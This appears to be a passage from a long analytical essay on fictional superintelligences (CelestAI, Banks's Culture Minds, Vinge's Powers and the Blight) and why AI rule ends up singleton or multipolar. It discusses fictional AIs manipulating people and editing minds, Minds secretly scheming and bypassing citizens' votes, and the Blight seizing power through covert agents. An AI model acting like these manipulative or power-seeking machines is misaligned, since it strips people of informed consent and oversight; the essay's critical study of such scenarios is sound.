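The speed of light leaves one possible threat. A distant civilisation might have built a superintelligence that could have been expanding for just as long, and CelestAI couldn't have prevented that by deleting websites. If the two met as equals, the universe would be multipolar, but no human would have brought that about.

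### Why nobody talks it out of its goal

Caroline could defeat Prime Intellect because its goal depended on whether the people in its care were still human, and it wasn't sure they were. CelestAI has much less room for doubt. It has Hanna's definition, and it has complete knowledge of the mind of anyone who uploads, so it can measure how satisfied they are. David compares the bits he has earned for an epiphany with those for a particularly good round of sex, and wonders whether the epiphany will really make him four times happier. If a resident tried Caroline's argument, that everybody in Equestria is as good as dead, CelestAI could answer with its measurements of how satisfied they are.

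Moral arguments wouldn't work either. CelestAI understands human morality and claims that its actions are not unethical even by human standards, though TV Tropes observes that it never specifies whose standards. But it doesn't act on morality, so proof that a plan was cruel would matter to it only if the cruelty left a human's values less satisfied.

An argument could change CelestAI's mind about how to reach its goal, but changing the goal itself would be harder. CelestAI would judge any proposed new goal by its current one, and a CelestAI that cared about something else would probably produce less satisfaction through friendship and ponies. Anyone proposing a new goal would have to show that it served the current one better, which would make it more a means to that goal than a replacement for it.

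There is also hardly anybody left to challenge CelestAI. Hanna herself uploads and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the cartoon. People who refuse to upload eventually die on Earth. Those who upload and regret it can ask CelestAI to alter their minds, as Lars did. CelestAI often lets people believe they are outwitting it when they are doing what it wants, so it could presumably provide a tyrant for any resident who longed to overthrow one.

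Many residents would see no reason to complain. Each lives in a *shard*, a version of Equestria CelestAI has designed around them. David's has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Lars's has close to a hundred. Everyone is in perfect health, and "dying" means some pain and a trip to the hospital. CelestAI doesn't make everything easy, because some people value difficulty. David has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he prefers to. Residents can still suffer mentally, although CelestAI does its best to reduce this. Some can die permanently if they ask to and CelestAI is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Nobody can return to Earth, because it is now part of the computer.

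It is harder to say how much their contentment proves. David gets love and magic, which he wanted as a human, so his approval is some evidence. Lars's approval is much weaker evidence, because CelestAI edited his brain before he gave it. Uploading also changes everyone a little. New ponies immediately know how to move and which social gestures to use, and they find other ponies attractive.

### Horror story or near-utopia?

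Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, and the horror reading seems to be the intended one. According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told it was cosmic horror instead of wish-fulfilment. The wiki's first reason for reading it as horror is that CelestAI is gaining enough influence over the real world to make almost anyone agree to upload, however reluctant they are. It also cites what the people who stayed behind must have gone through as they watched civilisation collapse around them, and what happened to planets with intelligent life when CelestAI arrived.

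Some readers still want a CelestAI of their own. Irpan (2023), in *efnw 2023*, describes a My Little Pony fan who decided to have one and trained a generative AI to play the part. The AI did reasonably well as long as the conversation stayed on ponies. Irpan wasn't sure this was the right reaction to the story.

A 2016 post, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the website of the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting with its own godlike AIs, takes a middle position. It calls Iceman's story a perfect example of what happens when the makers of such a machine get only the tiniest detail wrong. It finds it horrifying that CelestAI creates thinking beings as instruments for satisfying other thinking beings, and that it satisfies people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical. But most of humanity survives as minds recognisably descended from the originals,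 and they get what they value. The post concludes that these humans were absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who might try to build a god, especially given the other AI projects in the background.

*varieties of doom* goes further towards the near-utopian reading, though also with reservations. It calls the story "quasi-utopian" and only nominally horror, and says its main effect on readers is to make them want pony heaven. (Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast.) In its view, Equestria solves a real problem. If machines became better than people at everything, including friendship, people might be left alone with their own inferiority. CelestAI could be everybody's only companion, but most people would resent spending all day with something so obviously better than them. So it surrounds them with friends they can live among and lets them forget that it runs Equestria.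 The essay's guess is that this would work.

The same essay also offers the bleakest description of Equestria, as a terrarium in which everyone you meet is CelestAI in disguise. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that the made-to-order ponies are full people. If the ponies are people, David has real company, however suspicious its origins; otherwise he is alone with a machine that knows exactly what to say. Butterscotch's new neural network suggests that she, at least, is a person. CelestAI insists that its own friendship is real even though it serves a purpose.

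Much of the disagreement comes from what each reader compares the ending with. Equestria is a very lucky outcome compared with ordinary death or a plague that leaves everyone grinning, but a catastrophe compared with what Hanna might have built with slightly better definitions. The near-utopian reading also works best for a reader who considers only Equestria's residents. Outside Equestria, CelestAI is exterminating intelligent species for their raw materials, so however happy the ponies are, the ending is good only if those victims don't count.

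A defender could reply that this is a separate fault, because with a wider definition of "human" the same machine would have invited every species it met instead of eating some of them. That seems right, and the change would remove the worst thing in the story. But it wouldn't help Lars, and readers would still disagree about whether a life can go well when something else has arranged both the life and the person's agreement to it.

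### How this ending differs from Prime Intellect's

Prime Intellect can more or less finish its main duty, preventing harm to humans, but CelestAI can never finish because its goal is to keep increasing a quantity. Both machines are terrible for aliens, though Prime Intellect keeps them inactive and could in principle bring them back, while CelestAI has rebuilt their planets as hardware.

Humans can't rewrite either machine's goal, but Lawrence's display lets Caroline see whether her argument is working. Nobody in Equestria has such a display, and most residents don't know there is anything to stop.

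Prime Intellect's rule ends, or at least seems to, but nothing in *Friendship is Optimal* suggests that CelestAI's ever will. CelestAI is closer to what Lawrence would have built with a better design. It keeps most of its subjects happy and has no weak point for someone like Caroline to find.

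## Why does no single Mind rule Banks's Culture?

CelestAI is the only superintelligence on Earth because it came first and prevented any others. The Culture has millions of Minds, and in roughly nine thousand years none has taken charge of the others. Banks gives most of his reasons in *A Few Notes on the Culture*. One is a decent argument that coercing anybody in space is hard. The others mostly depend on how he chose to imagine Minds, and his own novels give some reason to doubt them.

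Humans don't hold the Minds back. Any citizen, human or machine, can call a referendum on anything, and each has one vote, but a machine usually carries out the result. Starships don't need people aboard. Banks describes the humans on them as somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, though even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen if they suggest a detour to see a supernova. *A Political History of the Future* (2018) notes how odd it is that the most anarchically free society imaginable has AIs for a government.

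### Ships are hard to push around

An army can besiege a rebellious town on a planet, but Banks thinks sieges stop working once people live in space. Ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient to survive there, so a distant government has little to withhold from them, and those with engines can leave. The government can still attack, since life-support systems are fragile, but it might destroy the whole ship and lose whatever it wanted from the people on board. Banks also thinks making an example of rebels doesn't help much, because by his estimate killing a hundred of them produces two or three hundred more.

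He admits that a breakaway could fail, and in his history earlier ones probably had before the Culture's founders got free of their governments and corporations. But rebels need to win only once, so the rulers have to win every time. As with Caroline's argument about pleasure stimulation, though, the odds might not stay fixed, because a government that crushes one revolt can use the time it gains to make the next one harder.

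The Idiran War, the setting of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is a good test of Banks's argument. The Idirans are a religious empire committed to taking and holding territory. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Heath (2017) quotes the novel's account of the early fighting, in which the Culture mostly retreated while it built warships. It had no capital to defend, and it could move its Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across, or evacuate and abandon them. The Idirans had to guard everything they took. The war caused 851.4 billion casualties and destroyed more than 91 million ships, so Culture ships could evidently be destroyed, but they were hard to rule, as Banks's argument predicts.

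However, it predicts this only for an enemy that wants subjects. An empire gains nothing by wrecking a ship it wants to tax, but CelestAI could turn the wreckage into computronium. CelestAI probably wouldn't even need to attack, since it could talk the crew into uploading. Banks also says that his estimate of how many rebels each execution creates depends on human nature, and a superintelligence might understand human nature well enough to avoid creating any.

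The argument also doesn't explain why, when the founders' AIs began to outgrow them, the first to pull ahead didn't take over. The Culture developed AI at about the time it moved into space, so perhaps several independent ships had their own AIs and none had much of a head start. This is a guess, because Banks never wrote that story. The novels take place thousands of years after a single machine would have had its best chance to take over. In a 2010 interview, which Roberts (2014) published after Banks's death, Banks said that the Culture's history probably contained a lot of conflict but that he had never worked it out.

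### Every large ship carries the whole Culture

By the time of the novels, no Mind seems far ahead of the rest. The Culture's largest ships, General Systems Vehicles (GSVs), are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each knows everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do. Banks compares them to fragments of a hologram, in which every piece contains the whole picture. A GSV needs only raw material from outside. If an enemy destroyed all but one, the survivor could in principle rebuild the Culture.

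This would make a decisive strategic advantage very hard to get. Prime Intellect won because it alone understood the Correlation Effect, whereas a Mind that made such a discovery would have to hide it from millions of inquisitive rivals. It couldn't easily infect them either, because each Mind in *Matter* (2008) writes its own operating system. An attack that works on one may therefore fail on the next, a protection that Prime Intellect's copies lacked.

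But Banks only says that knowledge spreads like this, without arguing that it has to. His explanation also depends on slow progress, and he told Roberts that the novels take place in a stable period of mature technology. If Minds instead doubled their abilities every week, a ship four weeks ahead would be sixteen times as capable as the others, and having all of last month's knowledge wouldn't protect them.

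The sharing is also incomplete, because each GSV knows everything the Culture knows except what other Minds keep secret. In *Excession* (1996), a black sphere that seems to be older than the universe appears near Culture space, and nobody can find out what is inside. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang tries to manage the response. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) highlights a passage about Minds' scheming, which can include hiding the discovery of an entire civilisation from one another.

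One of the ships in that novel, the *Sleeper Service*, has supposedly dropped out of the Culture to pursue its own odd interests, but it turns out to have 80,000 remote-controlled warships. That supports Banks's point about self-sufficiency, since nobody is going to bully a ship that can produce such a fleet. It also shows how much an ambitious Mind could do without help. Fortunately for the galaxy, the *Sleeper Service* mainly wants to reconcile two former lovers, because it blames itself for their separation. Banks has to explain why Minds in general have such benign preferences.

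### Minds that would find conquest dull

Banks's answer is that other AIs design the Minds within broad limits, but make each one want to live, experience things and understand them, and find its own thoughts rewarding. The galaxy's physical laws are well understood, but most of what they have produced over billions of years is still unexplored, so a new Mind has plenty to do.

Banks argues that no Mind would want to fill the universe with copies of itself. A self-copying machine could do it, but he asks where the fun would be. He reasons that understanding means going from the unknown to the known, and a uniform universe would leave nothing to find out. He thinks an AI would find the idea mad, ludicrous and, worst of all, boring.

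If a Mind values novelty and conquest destroys novelty, the Mind has a reason to leave the galaxy alone. But Banks is wrong to extend this argument to "any self-respecting AI", because a machine can be intelligent without valuing novelty. CelestAI doesn't value it, and even if it could get bored, boredom wouldn't be a reason to forgo another galaxy's worth of satisfied ponies. The argument also allows for a Mind that would rather rule a varied universe than copy itself across a dull one.

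Banks accepts that a runaway self-copying machine appears now and then, probably by accident. He expects it not to last long against more rounded minds, which would rather adjust its software and befriend it. That is plausible if many Minds already exist and catch the machine early. Such a galaxy might well be good at stopping new singletons, but that doesn't explain how it became multipolar.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks adds that AIs take after the civilisation that made them. Fetlińska recounts the novel's explanation that nobody with any sense would build a mind that was greater than their own and loathed them, so makers leave something of their own character in it. Some civilisations tried to avoid this by building "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values. These AIs Sublimed, or left the material universe for good, almost as soon as they existed.

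Fetlińska thinks the Minds' inherited character explains why they look after people they don't need. They have feelings, so they form attachments. She gives the example of a lesser machine, the intelligent spacesuit in the short story "Descendant". It carries its dead owner for thirty-four days, although it could travel faster without him, and when someone asks why, it calls this sentiment.

In many stories about superintelligence, a machine with no human values kills everybody, but Banks stipulates that such machines, his perfect AIs, Sublime. This doesn't cover machines whose human values are slightly wrong, such as CelestAI. Subliming also removes the older civilisations that might otherwise have become powerful enough to rule everyone. In comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader calls Subliming a literary dodge of the problem of machines that keep improving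 themselves. Another wishes Banks had left it out, and would find it easier to accept a galaxy where nobody had thought of self-improvement than one with a bad excuse for its absence.

Banks told Roberts that the Culture has put off Subliming to stay and make the physical universe better, and that leaving would be selfish. So the Minds that remain are the ones that care what happens here. That makes them better company for humans, though it might also make them more inclined to interfere.

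### Manners, and what stands behind them

The Culture has no laws. A person who behaves badly stops getting invitations and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a *slap-drone*, a small robot that follows them for life and stops them from killing again. Banks says the Culture keeps strictly to one rule, that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

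A few AIs turn out badly too, and they can choose a redesign they cooperate in, a smaller role than they might have had, or exile under restrictions. Banks doesn't say what happens to one that refuses all three. Somebody has to enforce the restrictions on exiles, and if the exile is a Mind, that would presumably take other Minds. The Minds' good manners are therefore backed by force, although the Culture rarely has to use it.

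This mechanism is reasonable if most Minds are decent and no single one can beat the rest. Like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for multipolar outcomes, it would work much less well if the AIs shared a fault. The Minds might share one, because AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history.

In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's minds without permission. Other Minds find this disgusting and shun the ship, but it keeps flying and can still read minds. Reputation can punish a Mind that cares about company, but it doesn't physically stop one that is willing to be lonely.

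The Interesting Times Gang is a more serious case. Some of its members have manipulated the Affront, a species notorious for cruelty, into stealing mothballed Culture warships, which would give the Culture an excuse for a war to end that cruelty. The critic David Horwich writes in Strange Horizons that this cabal tries to subvert the main line of Culture policy and fails, but nearly brings about a disaster. The conspirators are a handful of well-meaning Minds who want to make this decision for the Culture, not to rule it, and they almost succeed in bypassing trillions of citizens who would normally get a vote on a war.

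### Is the Culture a singleton anyway?

Bostrom's definition allows for a singleton with nobody in charge, if its members share values or a code that reliably settles their disputes. Minds share a good many values, watch one another and punish offenders. On one point they also seem ready to use force. A citizen who wants to be emperor of some backward planet may take a ship and go there, but Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, will follow and do whatever it thinks necessary to stop them harming the inhabitants. (Banks says most megalomaniacs settle for elaborate virtual-reality games.)

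Who can overrule whom depends on how much of the galaxy one considers.

| Domain | Who can overrule everyone else? | What could change that? |
|---|---|---|
| A starship | Its Mind | Passengers can leave, and other Minds can put pressure on it |
| An Orbital | A majority of residents, acting through the AI at its hub | Another vote, if the AI carries it out |
| The whole Culture | Nobody, if enough members object | Part of the Culture can break away |
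| The galaxy | No known civilisation | One could conquer or absorb the others |

A Mind is close to a dictator aboard its own ship, even if it behaves politely. The case for calling the whole Culture a singleton is much weaker, mainly because the Culture split over the Idiran War. Before the war, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight. The minority rejected the result, declared itself neutral and became the Peace faction. Many of its members stayed outside the Culture after the war because the Culture wouldn't renounce the future use of force. Banks writes that the remaining faction has millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and entire star systems.

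Shared values don't function as a top-level agency if they don't produce agreement on whether to fight the largest war in the Culture's history, and the dissenters can leave with that much hardware. The majority may have been strong enough to force the Peace faction to fight. If so, its choice not to doesn't count against it under Bostrom's definition, which is about ability. But given what Banks says about coercing ships, the majority probably couldn't have got much useful fighting out of the faction's ships.

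Leaving is easier for a large faction than for an individual, though. A person who renounces the Culture loses access to its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival in their chosen civilisation so that they don't start with too great an advantage. The Peace faction was large enough to set its own terms for leaving.

Heath gives a reason to think the Culture might eventually become a singleton. He argues that societies used to spread because they worked well. Rome had an effective empire and Han China an effective bureaucracy, and others copied them or had to submit to them. Once technology solves the practical problems for everyone, cultures can compete only on how well they spread, and the most contagious one wins. The Culture spreads through Contact. Its citizens have everything except a sense of being useful, and Contact supplies this by improving other societies, which in practice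 means making them more like the Culture. Because the work that gives its citizens a purpose also spreads their culture, they have no reason to stop. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that forcibly assimilates everyone it meets, except that Banks gets readers to sympathise with the Culture.

Horwich quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that fits this reading. It compares the Culture to a cancer that will keep growing as long as anyone lets it. If the Culture grew until every civilisation shared its values, the galaxy might become one of Bostrom's singletons without anyone conquering it.

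Banks denies that Contact works like this. He writes that it tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential rather than turn them into miniature Cultures, and that it doesn't much encourage immigration, which would look like disguised colonialism. Heath can answer that people in the Culture would naturally believe this about themselves, and a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) accuses the Culture of wanting others to be like it. A better objection is that the Culture beat the Idirans by building warships, which is a clearly practical advantage. Heath's contagion also produces copies, which needn't act together. The Peace faction, for example, left the Culture with most of its values but wouldn't fight beside it.

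The Culture also shares the galaxy with other civilisations, and it can't reliably control even the weaker ones. Banks counts a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations and hundreds of minor ones, all apparently within reach. In the background to *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly interferes with the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, to make their society more equal. This causes a civil war that kills billions, and some of the survivors later try to destroy an Orbital in revenge. The Culture stops the attack, but a singleton would have to be able to prevent every such threat, including those from its equals.

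The Culture also has superiors. The sphere in *Excession* is a conscious being that acts as a bridge for travellers between universes, and it decides that the local civilisations aren't ready to learn about whatever lies beyond. It can release a wave of energy that threatens even the *Sleeper Service*, but it then leaves. Perhaps something like it could overrule the whole galaxy if it wanted to, in which case the galaxy might have an absent ruler. The novels show the Culture as one power among several, and as multipolar internally too, at least among those with enough ships.

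### What is left for the humans to do?

Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, calls the Culture the science-fiction utopia to beat, but he objects to its Minds. In *Amputation of Destiny* he compares them to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Aslan defeats the witch himself and could have led the armies without the four children who supposedly save Narnia. Likewise, a Mind could do anything important that a human does in the Culture, and do it better and in an instant.

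His complaint is that people who live alongside Minds are no longer the main characters in their own history, even if the Minds are neither cruel nor meddling. He suspects that most readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. He would have people grow slowly into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. The Culture's people don't seem to get any smarter with age, and most choose to die after about four hundred years.

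Yudkowsky also thinks that good works can't give the Culture's humans a purpose. Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* that helping other civilisations is the only justification for the Culture's easy life. Yudkowsky objects that this work ends when nobody needs rescuing, and that the Minds would finish it faster alone. If life in the Culture isn't worth living for its own sake, he says, it needs to change. He suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the humans' activities or changing the humans' emotions so that they don't mind the superintelligences' presence.

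He objects partly to the multipolar arrangement itself. He accepts building a superintelligence, but wants the first one, if possible, not to be a person, so that it doesn't compete with humans for the leading role. A single such machine, keeping to the background, might leave humans a larger part in their own story than a society of friendly Minds would. But it would also concentrate power far more, and if its makers got its goal wrong, no other Minds would be there to notice.

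One reader comments on the essay that humans need the Minds because without them somebody would always be trying to seize power. That is probably true, but Yudkowsky's background machine could prevent this just as well. Another comment raises a harder problem. If people can grow into Minds at their own pace, somebody out of six billion will choose to grow very fast, and everyone else will be a supporting character again. Preventing that would require an authority that could limit people's intelligence, which sounds a lot like a singleton.

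Banks seems less troubled by the idea of being second-best. He told Roberts that creative work matters a great deal in the Culture, but that people do it because they enjoy it. They can't be doing it to prove their brilliance, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. Many people already play the piano this way. It's a good answer for art and games, but it doesn't address Banks's own statement that the need to feel useful is the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within.

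In *Consider Phlebas*, a handful of humans have good enough judgement that Minds consult them. Some citizens also have their personalities copied into AIs when they die, so the path upward that Yudkowsky wants partly exists. But consulting a handful of people gives the rest of the Culture's thirty trillion little more to do, and hardly anyone there treats becoming a Mind as the natural next step in life.

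### Utopia, or a very comfortable cage?

Some readers go further than Yudkowsky and treat the Culture as a dystopia whose inhabitants don't realize it is one. A version of this argument that appeared on LessWrong in 2025 starts from how alike the humans are. Thirty trillion people from several species ought to include every kind of crank and tyrant, yet nearly all of them are tolerant, sociable and harmless. When the Culture wants somebody ruthless, it tends to hire an outsider. The argument is that the Minds may have produced this uniformity through genetic changes or extremely good propaganda.

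Birth rates are the best evidence. People in the Culture can change sex at will, and by convention each person gives birth to one child, which keeps each generation about the same size as the last. If a thousand people each gave birth to ten children instead, and raised them to do the same, their eleventh generation would outnumber the present Culture. This would take about 550 years if they had their children by the age of fifty. The Culture is some nine thousand years old, so either nobody has ever tried this or something stops those who do.

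One innocent explanation is that a cult's children might grow up and prefer the ordinary way of living. Another is that a cult would need somewhere to put its billions of members, and the Culture's ships are people who can refuse to carry them. But that power to refuse gives the Minds a veto over any human movement large enough to matter, which is more or less the dystopian reading.

Marain, the Culture's common language, also supports this. Minds designed it to shape how its speakers think. Banks told Roberts that it encourages clear, rational and even humane thought, and conceded that it is therefore not culturally neutral. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs points to *The Player of Games* (1988), where a drone notices a Culture man's personality changing after he speaks the language of a crueller empire for too long. Jacobs concludes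 from this and from the Chelgrian disaster that the Minds' power is largely one of control, since they manage people who speak their language and use their drugs but are much worse at predicting anyone else.

He is also bothered by the end of *Look to Windward*, when a Culture assassin tortures a Chelgrian to death with no witnesses, then stays for a while to watch the body. If the point were to frighten other enemies, somebody would have to find out how the Chelgrian died. Banks may just have got carried away, but the New Atlantis essay raises the possibility that something in the Culture has gone wrong.

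The novels are a poor sample of the Culture, however, because most of them follow Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that does its spying and dirty work. Ordinary citizens barely appear, so their sameness could come from Banks's choice of characters. A society with excellent schools and no poverty or untreated illness might also produce fewer tyrants without anyone tampering with its people. Some fixing of values may be necessary in any case, because a Culture equally open to every belief would have to be open to people who wanted to exterminate the rest.

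When CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he said that he absolutely would, and called it his secular heaven. He told Roberts that he had started out by trying hard to make the Culture look like the villain in *Consider Phlebas*, but that his writing probably endorses its point of view too much. The heads of some AI companies also admire the Culture. None of this proves the sceptics wrong, since an author can sincerely like a fictional society that is a cage. But Banks's comments make it unlikely that he meant the novels as a warning, which is how Iceman meant *Friendship is Optimal*.

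The dystopian reading is right that humans in the Culture couldn't take power back from the Minds. Their freedom lasts because the Minds want it to, and no vote could protect it if the Minds stopped wanting that. But the Minds do let people go, including people who want things the Culture hates, whereas CelestAI would find a way to make them want to stay. At the end of *Excession*, the human agent Genar-Hofoen, who prefers the Affront's company to that of humans, gets an Affronter body as his reward and goes to live with them.

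## What keeps Vinge's superintelligences from becoming one?

Banks had to explain why his Minds don't want to conquer one another. Vinge's Powers can't be relied on to behave well, but the laws of physics stop them from thinking in most of the galaxy. This protects lesser minds from the Powers much more than it protects the Powers from each other, and the plot of *A Fire Upon the Deep* begins when one of them sets out to rule.

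### Too deep to think

The four Zones of Thought are nested around the galaxy's core, and an EBSCO reference entry compares their shape to a child's toy top. They limit both how fast ships can travel and how intelligent anything can be.

| Zone | Travel | What can think there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths, around the core | Crews become too stupid to fly their ships | Almost nothing |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Slower than light | Humans and their equals, but no true AI |
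| Beyond | Faster than light | Human-level AI and, near the top, minds on the edge of the superhuman |
| Transcend, at the galaxy's edge and outside it | Faster than light | Powers |

Machines lose ability faster than brains do as they move towards the galaxy's core, but brains lose it too. Pham Nuwen, a human trader from the Slow Zone, joins an expedition of twenty ships towards the core, where his captain expects to find the most advanced civilisations. The ships lose touch with one another, and the survivors blame faulty parts. Pham later guesses that by the end he had an IQ of about 60. He remembers fooling with the life-support system, and that probably killed him. Long afterwards, somebody revives him in the Beyond.

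A Power that moved down into the Beyond would lose its intelligence in much the same way. It can send messages there, hire agents, or build machines in the Transcend that still work lower down, but none of the agents or machines can think as well as it does. SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep* highlights a passage in which Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian in the Beyond, compares people like herself to fish in a deep ocean. She reflects that the fishers above can't live in the depths but still have their lures. She also thinks that minds like hers probably wouldn't exist without the Zones.

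The Zones also make a monopoly harder. CelestAI prevented rivals by deleting research and recruiting the programmers who understood it. New Powers start out as civilisations in the Beyond, so a Power that wanted to do the same would have to police millions of worlds where it can't think. Some Powers apparently wait at the border instead and attack newcomers as they arrive, but newcomers have kept arriving for billions of years.

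### Short lives and other interests

Powers rarely stay in touch with the Beyond for more than five or ten years. At Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works, the staff jokingly call one customer Old One because they have known it for eleven years. Nobody knows what happens to the others. Perhaps they lose interest, die, or turn into something else. Ravna suspects that a mind that can change so quickly doesn't stay the same thing for long.

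Most Powers care very little about anybody in the Beyond. Some are malevolent and some are playful, but Ravna thinks hardly any would bother to wipe people out, much as people don't go into the woods to kill cockroaches. Old One, for example, does harm without malice. It wants information, so it pays extremely well to take over more than sixty per cent of Relay's capacity, which disrupts communications for an enormous number of inhabited planets.

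The Powers do struggle with each other. Old One says their conflicts are subtler than war because cooperation normally brings large benefits. It doesn't believe that a Power could gain from trying to kill the rest.

If every Power behaved like this, none would rule the Transcend for long. But one Power that lasted, wanted to rule and had no use for cooperation would be enough to change that. The evidence that Powers are short-lived is also rather thin. People in the Beyond can't tell a Power that has died from one that has stopped answering, so a quiet Power could have ruled the Transcend for ages without their knowing.

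### The Blight

Straumli Realm, a human civilisation near the top of the Beyond, sends researchers just across the border into the Transcend to study an archive that has been out of contact for perhaps five billion years. They hope to learn a few secrets and get rich. The archive contains recipes for building better computers, and the researchers follow them cautiously, using each machine to help build the next. The finished network becomes the Blight. In the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992), it means to regain the dominion it had five billion years earlier, and this time to hold it.

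Caution was unlikely to save the researchers. Many recipes exist for working safely in the Transcend, but people can test them only there, and the recipes themselves become intelligent once they are running. SuperSummary calls this the central paradox of the plot. Anyone who wants to control a superintelligence needs a superintelligent tool, which they must also control.

The archive evidently holds something besides the Blight. Two minds, copied from the researchers Sjana and Arne Olsndot, survive in the network although the Blight should have found and erased them. They take this as a sign that the archive may contain an antidote, and they plot to help the humans. When the staff flee in two ships, the Blight discovers that the frigate is carrying a data container from the archive and destroys it as it tries to escape. The Blight hardly notices the other ship, a freighter full of children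 in suspended animation. The freighter is carrying the Countermeasure, the one thing the Blight should have feared, which looks like grey mould on the walls.

The Blight then takes over one civilisation after another in the upper Beyond. A witness from Straum says some officials there began to behave as if they were somebody's fingers. The Blight destroys Relay with a few grams of self-replicating material that drifted in over several weeks, and kills Old One at the same time. Old One had dismissed it as a pitiful creature that couldn't kill another Power in a billion years. According to a later message on the galactic network, the Blight has murdered at least three Powers.

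The Blight also has servants who can go where it can't. The Skroderiders are plants that ride on mechanical carts, and they have traded peacefully in the Beyond for longer than almost any other species has existed. Pham works out that the Blight built the first carts so that it could control the riders. It can take over any Skroderider, and most of them don't know this. So although the Zones stop a Power from living in the Beyond, it can still rule there through agents.

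The Blight could therefore have become a singleton without conquering the Slow Zone. Nobody can threaten a Power from inside the Slow Zone, and by the time anyone left, the Blight would have controlled the regions they entered. Vinge's barrier would have let many simple civilisations survive in the Slow Zone while the Blight alone ruled the regions above it.

### Changing the physics

The freighter lands near the bottom of the Beyond, on the world of the Tines, doglike creatures with medieval technology who are intelligent only in packs. Ravna and Pham come to rescue the children, with a Blight-controlled fleet less than two days behind them. Old One had crammed a great deal of information into Pham's head as it was dying, which lets him direct the Countermeasure.

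Pham first uses the Countermeasure to pull the Slow Zone's boundary back, so that for a few minutes the planet has the physics of the upper Beyond, or perhaps of the Transcend. The sun goes dark because the Countermeasure is taking its energy. The enemy fleet also speeds up and is soon five minutes away instead of two days. But something very distant has received Pham's signal. The Slow Zone surges back outwards, past the planet and the fleet, until it reaches the Blight in the Transcend.

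The Countermeasure removes the conditions that let a superintelligence exist, so it doesn't need to be cleverer than the Blight, and nothing the Blight could think of would help. For those few minutes, a human being can overrule a Power, but he can't use this ability to govern anybody, and it kills him.

It also kills trillions of others, who could not be asked first. Across thousands of light-years, starships can no longer travel faster than light, worlds lose contact, and the machines that civilisations depend on stop working. Ravna thinks of a million civilisations dying, most of which had nothing to do with the Blight.

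Readers have disagreed about whether this counts as a victory. On a mailing list in 1997, Hal Finney compared it to burning down a village to save it. Damien Sullivan (1997), in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, answered that a small part of the galaxy had died to save the whole, though the galaxy was so big that even a small part was hard to imagine. He thought the Blight might otherwise have consumed the entire upper Beyond and the lower Transcend. His defence is reasonable if he was right about how far it would have spread, but much weaker if the Blight had some natural limit, as many experts in the novel believed until Relay fell.

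The danger remains at the end of the novel. The Blight's fleet is still thirty light-years from the Tines' world. Human ships have destroyed every vessel in it with engines suited to the Slow Zone, so the rest will need about a thousand years to arrive. Pham also suspects that the surge may seal the Blight in rather than destroy it. Something seems to have sealed it in before, and a later expedition could dig it up again. In *The Children of the Sky*, set ten years later, Ravna and the children try to build a society among the Tines and quarrel over how seriously to take the remaining threat.

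### Who made the Zones?

Just before he dies, Pham concludes that something beyond the Powers designed the Countermeasure. This fits a Skroderider myth in which their creator was destroyed by a catastrophe so vast that nobody now recognises it as the act of a mind. The characters never establish whether the Zones themselves are natural, but *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay about Vinge's prequel, attributes them to superhuman aliens who divided up the galaxy.

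Sullivan suggested that the whole universe might once have had the physics of the upper Transcend, and that the Blight, or several minds like it, had spread through much of it. In his account, someone then built the Zones, partly to deal with the Blight and partly to give young civilisations a safe place to develop. He admitted that the builders might only have adapted a natural structure, and that he couldn't explain why anyone would want the Unthinking Depths.

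Finney's arithmetic gives this some support. He suggested that an earlier surge had pushed the Slow Zone out into the Transcend, and that its boundary had been creeping back ever since. He estimated that it would have had to retreat about 10,000 light-years over five billion years, or two light-years every million years. Finney worried that five billion years was longer than the galaxy's recorded history, but Sullivan pointed out that it roughly matches the age of the Skroderiders. It also matches the age of the archive. At the same rate, a region that the new surge pushed back by a thousand light-years would need five hundred million years to recover.

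If the builders are still around, they look very much like a singleton, since they can overrule any Power and no Power seems able to overrule them. They would resemble the ruler in Bostrom's note that stays in the background and intervenes only to keep order. The Powers would then be like the fish in Ravna's ocean, free mainly because whoever is above them has other concerns.

Oddly, though, such a ruler let the Blight kill several Powers and acted only when a dying man called for help. This doesn't settle the question under Bostrom's definition, which depends on whether the builders could have prevented the killings. But they may not have been able to, because they could have died out long ago and left behind a machine that responds to a signal. In that case nobody is in charge, and the galaxy has a safety mechanism that no one living fully understands and that works only if someone happens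 to trigger it.

While drafting the ending, Vinge wrote in his notes that the Zones must be sentient, but also that the thing Pham summons isn't directly sentient. The finished novel leaves the question open. Its world is multipolar as far as any character can tell, but if the Zones are sentient, the many minds survive because a single authority above them allows it.

### An opaque wall

Vinge had a practical reason for inventing the Zones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from an AI, a computer network that "wakes up", a close link between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. He expected later events to be as hard for people to foresee as human history would have been for animals.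 He called this point the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working.

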